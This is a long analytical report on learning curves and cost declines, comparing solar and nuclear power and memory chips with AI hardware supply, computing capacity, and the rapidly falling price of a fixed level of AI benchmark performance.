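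Way and colleagues note in their 2022 energy study that nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have grown more recently. Yet its cost rose as cumulative production doubled repeatedly, so slow deployment can't explain why nuclear power didn't get cheaper as the others did. A rapid build-out of AI therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will get cheaper.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical explanation for why some technologies improve more slowly than others. In their model a technology consists of many components, and a change to one alters the cost of d components, itself included. An attempt at innovation has four steps:

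1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

Improvement gets harder as cost falls, because a randomly drawn design is less likely to beat the current one. Halving the cost of a component that affects only itself halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed, while halving the combined cost of three components that change together cuts that chance to an eighth.

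After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent 1 ÷ (γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and attempts keep pace with production, the learning rate is 50% when d is 1, 21% when d is 3, and 7% when d is 10. The total number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, so a very large machine with independent parts can improve faster than a small one in which every change affects other parts.

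In real designs some components have more connections than others, and the slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. The total cost then changes little for long periods, with occasional large drops. If several components are equally slow, their uneven progress averages out and cost falls more steadily.

The model fits the contrast between panels and reactors, since a change to a reactor's cooling system can affect its structure, its controls and its safety case. But the model can't explain why nuclear costs rose, because it discards every change that makes the design more expensive, and reactor builders had to accept some of those changes. Farmer and Lafond mention that making nuclear and coal power cleaner and safer added to their cost, so part of the increase paid for improvements that aren't reflected in the price per kilowatt-hour.

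Modularity is another common explanation. A factory that produced 1,000 megawatts of solar panels in 2012 made about 3.35 million panels, with about the same total capacity as one large reactor. The panel maker therefore repeats its process millions of times for every reactor built. It can also try a new method on a small batch, while a reactor builder may wait years to see the result of a design change.

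The more standardised a product is, the more the experience of building one unit helps with the next. Boeing kept the basic design of its wartime bomber fixed, while Lockheed's skills from building older airliners carried over only partly to a new version. Builders often adapt reactors to a particular site, customer and set of national rules, so each may be partly a first attempt. Solar panels are much the same everywhere, but installing them is local work. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar power system have not fallen as fast as panel prices.

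None of the three hindcasting studies measured any of these features, and solar panels and nuclear reactors differ in all of them, so comparing the two can't show which feature matters most. AI shares some features with each. Every copy of a model is identical and runs on mass-produced chips, but data centres are large construction projects, and companies often have to fit agents to their own software and procedures.

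### Forecasts that were too pessimistic, and failures missing from the data

Energy modellers badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of the annual decline in solar power system costs between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 15% annual decline cuts costs by 80%, compared with 23% for a 2.6% annual decline.

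Many of the models already contained learning curves, but their builders had added limits on how fast solar power could spread and minimum values for its cost. Without such limits, the models tended to install solar power faster than seemed physically or socially possible. Actual costs then fell below one assumed minimum after another. A simple learning-curve forecast published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of these projections.

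Way and colleagues tested a learning curve with error margins by using earlier data to forecast the past costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. Most of the actual costs fell within the forecasts' 95% range. The method did worse for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen and had a short, volatile cost record.

Experts do not always underestimate progress. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The energy models were also more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels than for solar power. For both solar and nuclear power, forecasters would have been more accurate if they had extended the past trend.

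That advice works best for technologies already known to have a lasting trend, and the datasets contain too many of those. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased, because it comes largely from learning curves that other researchers had chosen to publish. They also think the 20% learning rate of the early studies is almost certainly a product of selective sampling. Many of the chemicals in the database come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which helped popularise learning curves. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which a product that failed early would not have.

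Farmer and Lafond then removed another 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and sugar, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They used each technology's full history to make this selection. A forecaster working earlier, such as someone predicting nuclear costs in the 1960s, could not have known which technologies would fail the test.

They also repeated the analysis on random halves of the dataset to check whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. The errors grew in much the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few products, but the check can't correct for the bias toward successful technologies, because every half comes from the same dataset.

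The hindcasts therefore give a fair idea of how long a cost decline tends to continue once it has lasted several years, but not of how often new technologies start to get cheaper. Way and colleagues cite carbon capture, whose cost has not declined at all in about 50 years of commercial use to help extract oil.

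## Computer chips and the growth of AI computing capacity

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. A decade later he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. Moore's law describes change over time and doesn't account for how many chips are made. Chipmakers began planning their factories and products around it, so it may have been partly self-fulfilling, as critics suspected the Air Force's learning curves were.

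Sahal showed that a cost falling at a steady rate over time will also fit a learning curve if production grows at a steady rate. Suppose the cost of a transistor halves every two years. If the total number of transistors ever made doubles every year, the fitted learning rate is 29%. If an analyst counts chips instead, and the total number ever made doubles only every four years, the same fall in transistor cost gives a learning rate of 75%. Both figures follow from the assumed growth rates, so neither is evidence that making more chips lowered the cost.

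### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied that question with better data than most studies had. It used quarterly figures for individual firms making seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, between 1974 and 1992. The data did not include the firms' costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed.

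The average learning rate was 20%, the same as Wright found for aircraft labour. Firms also learned from their rivals. One more chip made by another firm lowered a company's costs about a third as much as one more chip of its own. If a firm had a tenth of world output, its rivals made nine chips for every one it made, so on these estimates about three quarters of its learning came from their production. Spillovers were as strong between countries as within them, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

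Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips carried over to the next in only two of the seven generations. A company that was very good at making one chip usually had to start a new learning curve with its successor, much as Lockheed did with the shorter version of its airliner. Memory still kept getting cheaper because each new generation stored more on a chip, a gain that learning rates measured within a generation leave out.

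### How much computing power a dollar buys

AI chips have also improved mainly through new designs. Epoch AI calculates that the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on them grew by about 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

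A longer comparison gives the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is an annual factor of 37^(1/9), or about 1.49.

Progress was much less even from year to year. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The older H100 got only slightly cheaper, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, even though cumulative spending on the H100 and its close relative the H200 more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes a constant price for every other chip, so its data cannot show whether those chips got cheaper as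 more were sold.

These are also prices rather than production costs, except for Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies design chips for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin.

A learning rate of 21% would fit this record, with a range of 16% to 25% across the confidence interval for the price trend. Epoch AI estimated that total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, which amounts to 1.7 doublings. Performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so a unit of computing power gets 33% cheaper each year. Spread over 1.7 doublings, that is a 21% price decline per doubling.

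The 21% learning rate is very close to the rates for aircraft and memory chips, but we can't distinguish a learning curve from a time trend with only three years of steep growth. If total computing power grew by only 50% a year, a 21% learning rate would make computing power about 13% cheaper each year, while the time trend would still make it 33% cheaper.

### How fast capacity is growing

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI adds that buyers may have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

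Better chips account for a little under half of this growth. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much every year and sales of computing power rise 2.5-fold, spending must be rising by about 68% a year. Epoch AI's price series shows a similar increase of 63%, from about $120 billion spent on the chips it covers in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025.

Spending on that scale is getting harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings.

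Computing capacity would keep growing even if annual spending on chips stopped growing. The installed stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so chips sold in that year made up about 62% of it. Spending the same amount the next year on chips that provide 49% more computing per dollar would add another 92%, nearly doubling the stock. This ignores the retirement of old chips.

The capacity to run agents grew even faster, by 4.6-fold over the same year on Li's estimate, because newer chips have improved more in memory and chip-to-chip communication than in arithmetic.

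Memory matters so much because a system must hold the whole model before it can serve anyone. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the open model from the earlier estimate of token supply, take up about 500 gigabytes. They fill nearly half of the roughly 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory in a server with eight H200 chips, but less than 4% of the memory in a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The remaining space holds the record of each session's text, about 4.5 gigabytes for a session of 128,000 tokens.

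A large rack can also serve more sessions at once with each read of the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI calculated that a GB200 rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions share each read if each session has 8,000 input tokens, or about 130 if each has 25,000. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the records of long agent sessions can outgrow the fast memory, and the system must then move them quickly to and from slower storage.

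A new chip can serve many times more AI agents than one from an earlier generation. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replays real coding-agent sessions on a system to find how many agents it can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results on this test as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold gap. The GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast in peak 8-bit arithmetic. The results are probably close to the best case because they are Nvidia's own for its newest product, and older chips would do better with a smaller model.

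Li expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Part of the recent gain comes from replacing older chips with a new generation, which can happen only once per generation. If a unit of computing power on new chips supports three times as many agents as one on old chips, raising the new chips' share of total computing power from 20% to 75% multiplies the average number of agents per unit by 1.8, which happens to be the gap between Li's two growth rates. Replacing all the remaining old chips would then multiply the average by only 1.2.

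Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold. Capacity can grow at the faster rate while memory is the tighter constraint, but in the long run computing power becomes the limit and growth slows to the lower rate. Nvidia's Rubin chips may bring another jump, so the slowdown could be uneven.

### The physical limits on supply

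**High-bandwidth memory.** An AI chip needs stacks of DRAM beside its processor to supply data quickly enough. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Li and Bye treat its supply as the limit on AI chip production through 2027. Memory makers can convert existing lines within months, but a new factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip.

Converting factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory reduces the output of ordinary memory. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that one wafer of high-bandwidth memory uses as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory. With both kinds scarce, memory makers' profit margins have risen to levels that would have seemed implausible a few years ago. Irwin and Klenow's 20% learning rate came from this industry. Practice may still be lowering the cost of making a memory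 chip, but because of the shortage, buyers do not benefit.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls nearly all capacity for CoWoS, the leading method. Epoch AI identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

Packaging has expanded faster than the other parts of the chip supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years and was still too small. Tom's Hardware cites projections that TSMC's capacity would grow from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that supply would then be about 10% short of demand, compared with 20% at the start of the year. There is little public evidence on whether higher volume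 has made packaging cheaper. The shortage has affected who gets chips, and suppliers told Creative Strategies that Nvidia was securing most of TSMC's additional capacity.

**Chip factories.** TSMC also makes the great majority of the most advanced processors. Its first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from groundbreaking in 2021 to volume production. Costs fall as a new factory produces more chips, because engineers find and remove the causes of defects, and more of the chips on each wafer work.

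AI developers have more room to expand in advanced processor production than in memory or packaging. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI developers can still take processor capacity from phone and laptop makers by paying more for it, which is quicker than building a factory but raises prices for everyone.

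**Electricity.** AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Power plants and transmission lines often take several years to build, though some developers have started operating sooner by installing gas turbines on site.

Demand for power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while their computing capacity grew about 17-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose by about a third a year. If that holds across the industry and chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the new power needed each year would grow about 1.9-fold.

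Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so a power shortage delays the use of chips more than it raises the cost of running them. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year of continuous use costs about $1,000, compared with $26,000 for the chip. Doubling the price of power would add about $1,000 a year, which many buyers would pay to start sooner.

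**Data-centre construction.** A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. The record in August 2024 was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since then. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, roughly the pace at which the world's total computing power has grown since 2022.

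There is also a delay between when chips are sold and when they start running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running by then if the average delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six months.

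Scarcity can outweigh falling costs, and the clearest sign of this is in the rental market. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, even though new chips offered more performance per dollar than ever. A company renting chips to run agents could therefore have faced higher costs that year despite the better technology.

### Who uses the computing power

The best-known AI developers use less than half of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each of five leading developers had at the end of 2025, including what they rented from others.

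| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running. If only 12 million were running, the share would be just over half. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use AI chips for other purposes. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta used about half of its capacity to recommend posts and advertisements. Elsewhere,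 chips run smaller developers' models and open models, generate images and video, and support research in fields such as biology.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). In 2024, R&D had received the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than the final training of models for release. If the other four developers also split theirs evenly, the five had about 3 million H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. That is less than a fifth of the chips then running, so an estimate of agent numbers that assigns all the world's chips to inference reflects the hardware's capacity rather than how companies were using it.

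A developer can move chips from training to inference far faster than anyone can build new ones. It can also rent capacity, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. Renting has let the leading companies increase their computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

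The number of agents running the most capable models could therefore outgrow the world's chip supply for a while, but not indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than the chip industry. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, total capital spending on AI would have to more than double each year, even with improving chips, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

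## The falling price of a fixed level of AI performance

Each year a dollar buys about 49% more computing power in AI chips, but the price of a correct answer from an AI model falls much faster. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked this decline for Epoch AI using a fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. This price has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

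### How Epoch AI measured the price

Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. The cost of an answer depends on the price of each token and the number of tokens the model uses, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it reasons at length before answering.

One example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. (They date o3 to 31 January 2025, the release date of the smaller o3-mini.) This drop is much faster than the average of 13-fold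 a year, which would lower the price only about 47-fold in 18 months.

Prices fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on game puzzles and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics. Over a year, these rates compound to a 7- to 10-fold fall on game puzzles and a 16- to 19-fold fall on mathematics. Prices sometimes fell unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

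The decline also slows as a level of performance gets older. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Another likely reason is that developers focus on ability rather than cost when they build the first model to reach a score, which leaves easy savings for later models. If the logarithmic rate of decline slows evenly, a newly reached level of performance gets about 350 times cheaper in its first two years and less than five times cheaper in its third. A forecast for today's best agents therefore needs a faster rate of decline than a forecast for agents that match the best models of two years ago.

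Roodman and Bye also find that the price of AI has fallen 4 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century to 1973. These multiples compare logarithmic rates, so batteries took about 18 years to match AI's price decline in one year. Battery prices are consistent with this, having fallen a hundredfold between 1991 and 2024, or roughly 13-fold every 18 years.

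However, the records differ greatly in length. TechSpot points out that the AI data start in 2023, with earlier figures estimated, while the computing series ends in 2001. An average over many decades includes a technology's slow periods, and AI may not have had one yet. The products are also hard to compare, because two models with the same exam score can differ a lot in what else they can do, whereas a kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever generates it.

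### Separating hardware, competition and algorithms

Other estimates of the annual fall in price vary widely. The investment firm a16z found a roughly tenfold fall at a fixed score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. An earlier Epoch AI study found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but it measured the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token from any provider, and found a 5- to 10-fold annual fall between April 2024 and November 2025.

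They fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

where price is the cost of running a model on the whole benchmark and β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The score enters as ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), where Y is the share of correct answers. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts as almost four times as much progress as going from 50% to 55%. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

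To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of computing. The researchers attributed the gap between the overall and open-weight trends to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

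| Yearly fall in price, as a factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All causes multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms, about threefold a year, hardly changes with the choice of hardware figure. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% more performance per dollar, it is 3.1 on both benchmarks. But the estimate is what remains after subtracting the other two rows, so it includes anything they miss, such as improvements in chips' memory. It is also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval on GPQA Diamond of 1.5 to 6.8. When the researchers included every open-weight model, they found that the price fell only 1.2-fold a year before adjusting for hardware.

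For projecting the number of agents, the gain from better algorithms is more useful than the total fall in price. Better chips are already counted in the growth of computing power, and lower profit margins do not let a chip run more agents. Suppose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.2 a year. The number of agents of that quality that the world's chips could run would then grow about 8-fold a year. Using the full 13-fold price fall instead would give 34-fold growth, because it counts the chip improvements twice.

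In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies make large losses, so prices may be falling partly because investors subsidise users. A constant subsidy would not make prices fall. If a company charged its full cost one year and half its cost the next, and its price fell 13-fold, its cost would still have fallen 6.5-fold. For subsidies to explain the whole trend, the company would have to charge 8% of cost after one year and 0.6% after two, which no investor could support for long. Shrinking profit margins have a similar one-off effect. A seller whose margin falls from 80% of the price to 20% can cut its price fourfold without any saving in cost.

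Subsidies and margins can still distort a record this short. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) identifies May 2024 as the month when competition began to speed up the fall in prices. That month, OpenAI offered GPT-4-level performance for $5 per million input tokens instead of $30, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin a month earlier, so their estimate of competition's effect includes this price war and may be too high for later years.

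### Record scores and expensive models

Reaching a fixed score has become cheaper, but reaching the best score available at any time has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Newer models reached higher scores partly by being larger and reasoning for longer. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time disappears when the researchers hold the cost of the test fixed.

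Epoch AI argues that this burden may not last, because any given capability soon gets cheaper. That helps buyers who are content with last year's performance, but many buyers keep moving to newer models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from rival companies. In programming, which accounts for half of the classified usage, a leading model's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks. In translation the share did not decline at all, perhaps because older models already translate well enough. For coding agents, then, the falling price of a fixed level of performance may be a poor guide to what customers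 will spend.

Du divided models into three tiers, mainly by price, and estimated how long the typical price in each took to halve.

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Time for price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.5 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.6 years | 3% |

Even the economy tier's price fell by only 47% a year, about as much as Roodman found prices falling in a quarter. The main reason for the difference is that Du did not hold performance fixed. Du treats a 2026 flagship model as the same product as a much weaker flagship from 2024, so better performance at the same price does not count as a price cut. Because the tiers are defined partly by price, a flagship model that becomes cheap enough also drops out of its tier, which makes the remaining flagship prices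 look more stable. The results do show that top models have stayed expensive, but a steady percentage decline fits their prices so poorly that the 3.6-year figure means little.

Du also found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The quarterly ratios were 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The ratio fell below one when DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power rather than higher costs, which is plausible but assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs.

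Market-wide price indexes that adjust for quality fall more slowly than Roodman's measure. Zhang and colleagues estimate a decline of about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores and found a decline of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Roodman's measure follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so one cheap new model can lower it overnight, while a market-wide index also includes models that are poor value. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will see prices fall at closer to Roodman's rate.

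### When a cheap model only does well on the test

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet, where developers collect training text. A model trained on them can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The cheap models are also the later ones, which are more likely to have been trained on the questions, so this contamination can make the price of a given level of performance seem to fall faster than it does.

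Zhu tested how much this matters by removing six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, the yearly decline in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51, which is about the size of Zhu's main estimate of the whole decline. Prices still fell in every version. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but still distort estimates of how fast prices fall.

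A small model can also do well on exam questions it has never seen and still be unreliable in use. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. They would score almost the same on a test of separate questions, but on a 100-step task where any error causes failure, the first would succeed 37% of the time and the second 90%.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, is closer to what an agent does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance on it fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 47% yearly rise to a 32-fold yearly fall. The evidence for falling prices is therefore much weaker for the work that agents are supposed to take over than for exam questions. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task, adjusted for quality, has fallen.

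### How models came to need less computing

To produce a token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses, so a model with a tenth as many weights needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. Developers can therefore cut costs by building smaller models. In distillation, they train a small model on a large model's answers and worked reasoning, which teach it more than ordinary text would. But the small model learns mainly from examples its developers chose, which is one reason it may do worse on unfamiliar work than its test scores suggest.

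Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. Developers divide parts of the model into many blocks, called experts, and train a small router to pick a few for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, which Du describes as an 18-fold reduction in computing. The reduction is smaller relative to a conventional model that performs as well, because that model would need fewer than 671 billion weights. All the weights of a sparse model must also stay in memory. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of open-weight models, sparse models gave the best value at higher scores, while conventional ones were cheaper at the lowest scores.

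Lower numerical precision saves memory as well as arithmetic. A model with 671 billion weights takes up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 670 at 8 bits, and 335 at 4 bits. Chips can then fetch the weights in half or a quarter of the time, and many can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. Rounding the weights introduces small errors, so developers have to check that these don't add up to worse answers. This source of savings will run out fairly soon, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

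Batching spreads the work of fetching the weights over many users. Suppose fetching them takes 10 milliseconds and each session adds 0.1 milliseconds for its own stored text. One session alone waits 10.1 milliseconds for a token. With 100 sessions together, the chips produce 100 tokens in 20 milliseconds, or one every 0.2 milliseconds, about 50 times the rate for a single session. Adding more sessions can at most halve the time per token, because each session still needs its own 0.1 milliseconds.

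Better serving software avoids other wasted work:

- FlashAttention is a method that processes the context in blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory, which reduces slow trips to its main memory.
- Caching saves the processed form of text that an agent sends repeatedly, such as its instructions. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal rate.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens on average and adds one of its own, each pass yields four tokens instead of one.

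These savings multiply, so three methods that each halve the cost together cut it to an eighth. But most can be used only once on a given model. For prices to keep falling at the same pace, researchers have to keep finding new methods or getting more out of the old ones.

### Whether the fall is a learning curve

The learning exponent is calculated as it is for solar panels, by dividing the yearly rate of price decline by the growth rate of cumulative production, both in logarithms. With tokens as the unit of production, a 13-fold annual price fall gives a learning rate of 54% if cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year, and 67% if they grow fivefold. Both are well above the usual range of 5% to 40%. The tenfold figure matches Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in tokens processed. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly tokens on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion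 in October 2026, about 35-fold a year. OpenRouter is a single marketplace and may have grown faster than the whole industry, although they add that its volume grew no faster than Google's reported total.

The table shows the implied learning rate for several estimates of the price fall. It assumes that each growth rate is steady.

| Price estimate | Yearly fall | Tokens grow 5-fold | Tokens grow 10-fold | Tokens grow 35-fold |
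|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 67% | 54% | 39% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3-fold | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 20% | 14% | 9% |

AI's learning rate can look like the highest on record or like that of an ordinary industrial product, depending on the inputs and the unit of production. If we measure production in computing power, and it grows 3.3-fold a year, Roodman's price series implies a learning rate of 77%. We can't tell from any of these figures whether production caused the price decline.

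If the true learning rate is an ordinary 20%, tenfold annual growth in tokens would make AI 2.1 times cheaper each year through experience alone. Other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of 6.2 in Roodman's 13-fold fall. Experience would then account for a bit under a third of the decline on a logarithmic scale.

If a chip shortage slowed the growth of cumulative tokens from tenfold to threefold a year, the yearly price fall would shrink from 13-fold to 3.4-fold, assuming that growth in cumulative tokens causes the decline at a learning rate of 54%. The price would still fall 13-fold a year if the decline came entirely from research that the shortage didn't affect.

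### Research and production

Prices fall mostly when a new model comes out. Zhang and colleagues found that developers changed the price of a given closed model on OpenRouter in fewer than 5% of months. Zhu compared the same models over time and found that the price per token fell only about 7% a year. A company may sell trillions of tokens from one model without lowering its price. This pattern looks more like memory chips, where most of the progress came with each new generation, than like aircraft manufacturing, where each plane costs less to build than the last. Prices are imperfect evidence, because the cost of serving a model could fall while the developer keeps the savings as profit.

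DeepSeek's entry is also hard to explain if each company learns mainly from its own production. It had sold far fewer tokens than OpenAI when it undercut OpenAI's prices in 2024. By Du's estimate, its market share then rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. DeepSeek could have learned from its rivals, as memory-chip makers did. It could have read published research or studied how other models behave. It may also have accepted thin margins or losses to win customers.

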